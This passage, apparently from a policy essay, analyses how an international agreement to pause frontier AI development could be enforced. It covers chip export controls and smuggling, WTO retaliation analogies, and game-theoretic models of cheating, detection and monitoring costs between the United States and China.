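American export controls give some idea of how well a chip embargo would hold. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the controls assume somebody can check who uses a chip after its sale, detect shipments through third countries, and stop a buyer from renting computing power abroad or combining weaker chips. The controls provide none of these abilities. A 2025 report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New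 American Security estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The American restrictions of November 2026 on chips rented abroad suggest that buyers had also been getting round the controls by renting.

The controls may still have had a large effect, even if some chips got past them. China holds about 6% of the chips in Epoch's count, though it may also hold some of the chips with no known owner. The count doesn't show how many chips China bought legally, or how many it would have had without the controls.

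An agreement could do better than the present controls if all the suppliers and main buyers took part. Inspectors could then follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to be technically sufficient today, since governments could halt production at any factory that inspectors could not monitor. They don't consider whether governments would accept the commercial damage of halting production.

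Finding chips that are already hidden is harder. Epoch located facilities housing only 15% of the world's frontier chips, although it searched only for large sites and used public information. Meters built into the chips would help, but Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop them, and another four years to deploy them widely. By then chip production may be less concentrated, which would leave suppliers with less leverage.

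### When the United States or China cheats

Chip leverage also works much better against some violators than others. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American military support, so they would be very reluctant to cut off the United States. They could cut off China more easily, but China already does without many of the best chips.

| Violator | Who could realistically punish it | Main difficulty |
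|---|---|---|
| A small state | The United States, China and the chip suppliers | Finding a small hidden cluster |
| China | The United States and its allies | They already withhold many advanced chips |
| The United States | Mainly China | Chip suppliers depend on American protection |
| Both | Nobody of comparable power | The agreement has lost its enforcers |

If either of the two leading AI powers cheats, enforcement falls largely to the other. Even if every party has the right to punish a breach, in practice the agreement again relies on a single injured party to do so. The situation is much the same when the United States ignores a WTO ruling, except that the European Union and China can both hurt it with tariffs.

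Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They estimate that the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years if the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere. The two powers would therefore have much less time to deal with each other than with anyone else.

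### Why trade's remedy does not carry over

A country that faces an illegal tariff usually answers with a tariff. The equivalent response to forbidden AI training is to resume training, which makes the original problem worse. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries and assumes, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if both comply, 20% if one secretly advances and 40% if both race. Under these assumptions, a victim that retaliates by racing doubles the chance of catastrophe, including for countries that had no part in the dispute. Tariffs can also hurt bystanders, but seldom on this scale.

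Chip bans and financial sanctions hurt the violator without adding to the danger. They resemble the cross-retaliation that Ecuador, Antigua and Brazil considered, but under an AI agreement they would have to be the normal response.

The WTO's limit on the size of a penalty would not work either. Retaliation must be equivalent to the harm, but a forbidden run may do no measurable harm until it causes a disaster, so arbitrators would have to estimate the risk. Suppose they agreed that a run had a 1% chance of causing each of ten states a loss of 1,000. The expected harm, and therefore the penalty, would be 100, so a violator that expected to gain 150 would accept the penalty and carry on. This can be tolerable in trade, because a government that compensates its victim for the harm leaves it no worse off. Under an AI agreement, the victims would receive 100 in total but lose 10,000 if the disaster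 happened, and there might be nobody left to compensate them. To deter a violation, the penalty would have to exceed the violator's expected gain, whatever the measured harm.

Trade procedure is also far too slow for AI agreements. A WTO case can take 31 months or more to reach retaliation, long after a training run of several months would have finished. A government that lost its case would also find it harder to give up a trained model than to withdraw a tariff, because others would have to trust it not to keep a copy.

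### A breach that nobody can reverse

The repeated games described earlier assume that the violator will still be there to punish in the next period. A simple example, with invented numbers, shows what happens if it may not be. Suppose cheating gains a state 1 now. With probability p the state gets beyond the reach of punishment, which is worth another 10 to it. Otherwise the other parties stop it in time, and it loses 2 in every later period. With a discount factor of δ = 0.8, that loss is worth 2 × 0.8/0.2 = 8 today. The threat deters cheating if

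1 + 10p ≤ 8(1 − p),

which means that p can be at most 7/18, or about 0.39. If escape were impossible, the same penalty would be eight times as large as necessary. If escape were worth 100 instead of 10, p could be no higher than about 0.06.

In the two-party model, enough patience could sustain any promise worth making, but that is no longer true here if the prize for escaping also lasts. Suppose the 10 represents a gain of 2.5 in every later period. At δ = 0.9 the penalty is worth 18 and the prize 22.5, so the highest tolerable p rises only to 0.42. However patient the state is, the limit stays below 4/9, or about 0.44, because patience increases the value the state places on both winning the prize and avoiding the penalty.

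Early detection therefore matters more than it does in trade. It reduces p, while a larger fine does nothing to a violator that has already escaped. The agreement's design also affects p, as *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains. If the limits are built into the chips, an honest state has to disable them on its own chips before it can race again. This gives a violator that has secretly prepared a way around them a longer head start than it would get under an agreement the other side could abandon at once.

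### Models of an AI agreement

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Abraham, Kavner and Moon obtain a similar result from a fuller model. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can replace human thought in most economic and military work. In the one-off version of their game, two countries each choose whether to accelerate, and accelerating alone improves a country's chance of being first. If that improvement is worth more to a country than the additional harm each country suffers when either accelerates, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If it is worth less, each will hold back as long as it expects the other to do so.

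In the repeated version, AGI fails to arrive in any given round with probability q, and its arrival ends the game. Until then, each round of mutual restraint is worth r more to each country than a round of mutual racing, and a country that races alone gets t more than it would if both raced. Grim trigger, under which any acceleration starts a permanent race, sustains restraint if

h + rq/(1 − q) > (1 − q)g + qt.

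With g = 20, h = 10, r = 1 and t = 2, the one-off game is a prisoner's dilemma. If q = 0.9, AGI is ten rounds away on average, and restraint holds easily, by 19 to 3.8. If q = 0.5, AGI is two rounds away on average, and the two values are equal at 11. Below q = 0.5, the agreement fails. A threat to end cooperation deters less as the last round gets closer, even when nobody knows exactly which round will be the last.

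The model assumes that racing changes who reaches AGI first and how dangerous the result is, but not how likely AGI is to arrive in each round. If racing also made AGI arrive sooner, cheating would leave less time for punishment, and restraint would presumably be harder to sustain.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more pessimistic about repetition. In the one-off game, the United States and China sabotage each other even though cooperation would produce the most economic growth. Repeated play worsens the outcome, as do the prospect of a breakthrough weapon and the chance to strike first. Root finds conditions for cooperation only after adding dangers that accumulate and threaten both countries.

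Gan's model covers a single round of decisions during a planned 36-month pause, so it leaves out reputation and long-run punishment. Gan uses it to calculate how long a country has to respond to a breach. One country is six months behind the other and learns mostly from it. If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, the follower needs 12 months to overtake, because it has less to copy as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so after two years of full compliance, a secret programme would overtake the leader in only 5.7 months.

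In this model, a country that cheats scores 3.2 if nobody detects it in time. If the other side does, it restarts its own programme and the cheat scores 1.0. A country that complies scores 2.5 before the cost of monitoring, so a 32% chance of timely detection is just enough to deter cheating. As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors have to work harder to maintain that chance, and eventually the cost of monitoring exceeds each country's gain from the pause. With Gan's numbers, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, but if the cost doubles, the countries never agree to a pause.

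The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration and on the assumption that overtaking the leader is decisive in itself. In the same simulation, a leader that did nothing for the full 36 months would still reach the most advanced level of AI first after restarting. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would have much less reason to cheat.

A 32% chance of detection may deter a calculating government, but if deterrence failed, a secret programme would still succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% at the start of the pause would take about six times as much monitoring. At Gan's prices, this would cost each country 5.2, far more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. Trade negotiators can more easily accept an occasional successful breach because the damage is usually repairable.

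Gan's model also reverses a result from Maggi's model of trade, in which imbalance creates the need for third parties. In Gan's model, two countries with similar AI capabilities have more trouble enforcing an agreement, because neither has a lead that gives it time to respond. If a follower six months behind had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

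All of these models have only two players, so they can show when the United States and China could hold each other to an agreement, but not whether the Netherlands or South Korea would help or how much their help would add.

### If the violator is in danger too

A state that expects to lose control of what it builds has less reason to cheat. In the irreversibility example, suppose escaping punishment brings an 80% chance of the prize of 10 and a 20% chance of a disaster worth −45 to the violator. Escape is then worth 8 − 9 = −1, which cancels the initial gain of 1, so the state expects to gain nothing by cheating even if it is certain to escape punishment.

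Roussel and colleagues study this effect in a one-off game between two states that can race or pause. If a state races and wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. Their formulas give two thresholds when the states are evenly matched, the winner takes the whole prize, and technological uncertainty is at the paper's lower setting. Both states race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. Between these thresholds, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause.

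An agreement needs strong punishment only in the first case. In the middle range it needs inspections that reassure each side, and above that it hardly needs enforcement at all. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that a race is so dangerous to everyone in it that, once leaders understood this, the prospect of conflict might be enough to enforce a treaty.

But leaders' choices depend on the danger they see. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes the opposite assumption, that each state values its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Because falling behind is an immediate loss and losing control is a later risk, both states cut back on safety to go faster. Roussel and colleagues reply that concern is growing, and cite opinion polls, expert statements and government action such as the 2023 American executive order on AI safety. That order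 is a poor example because, as Ansari notes, the next administration revoked it in January 2025. Polls are also weak evidence of how a president would weigh a risk of disaster against a Chinese lead.

If two governments disagree about the risk, the one that sees less danger is more likely to cheat, and the other is less willing to respond by racing. Gan's model shows the second effect. With its basic payoffs, the victim will restart its own programme only if the chance that a race ends in catastrophe is below about 53%. In a scenario where that chance is 80% at the start of the pause, the leader would rather do nothing than race, so its threat to race deters nobody until about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. Penalties that don't involve racing, such as a chip embargo, are more believable here because the victim can impose them without increasing its own danger.

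### Is force the only thing that would stop a major power?

Sceptics doubt that any treaty between the leading powers could hold. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who in 2024 called the hope for a treaty on safety "fanciful". A government that expects superintelligence to decide the balance of power will accept almost any economic loss to get it. In the irreversibility example with a prize of 100, deterring a state with a 39% chance of escape would take a loss of about 16 in every later period, not 2. It is hard to imagine other countries imposing sanctions that severe on the United States or China, or keeping them up for years.

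Force might not stop a major power either. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that threatening to attack a rival's AI projects, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) favour, probably won't deter the rival, because it could prevent the attack if it finished its project first.

The sceptics' argument is about penalties, but an agreement can also make cheating less likely to succeed. Inspectors already in a data centre can report a forbidden run within hours, and the owner then has to stop or defy them openly. A government that wants to avoid them has to use undeclared chips, and the more it uses, the easier they are to find. If it throws the inspectors out, its rivals learn what it is doing while they may still have months to respond. A determined major power could still go ahead, but inspections would make a secret run slower and an open one riskier.

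Enforcement looks feasible against most states other than the United States and China, as long as those two both want it, chip production remains concentrated, and a dangerous training run still needs thousands of chips. The need for thousands of chips may be the first of these conditions to fail. If better methods reduced it to a few hundred, hidden clusters would be much harder to find, many more states could cheat, and a chip embargo would come too late to stop any state that already had enough.
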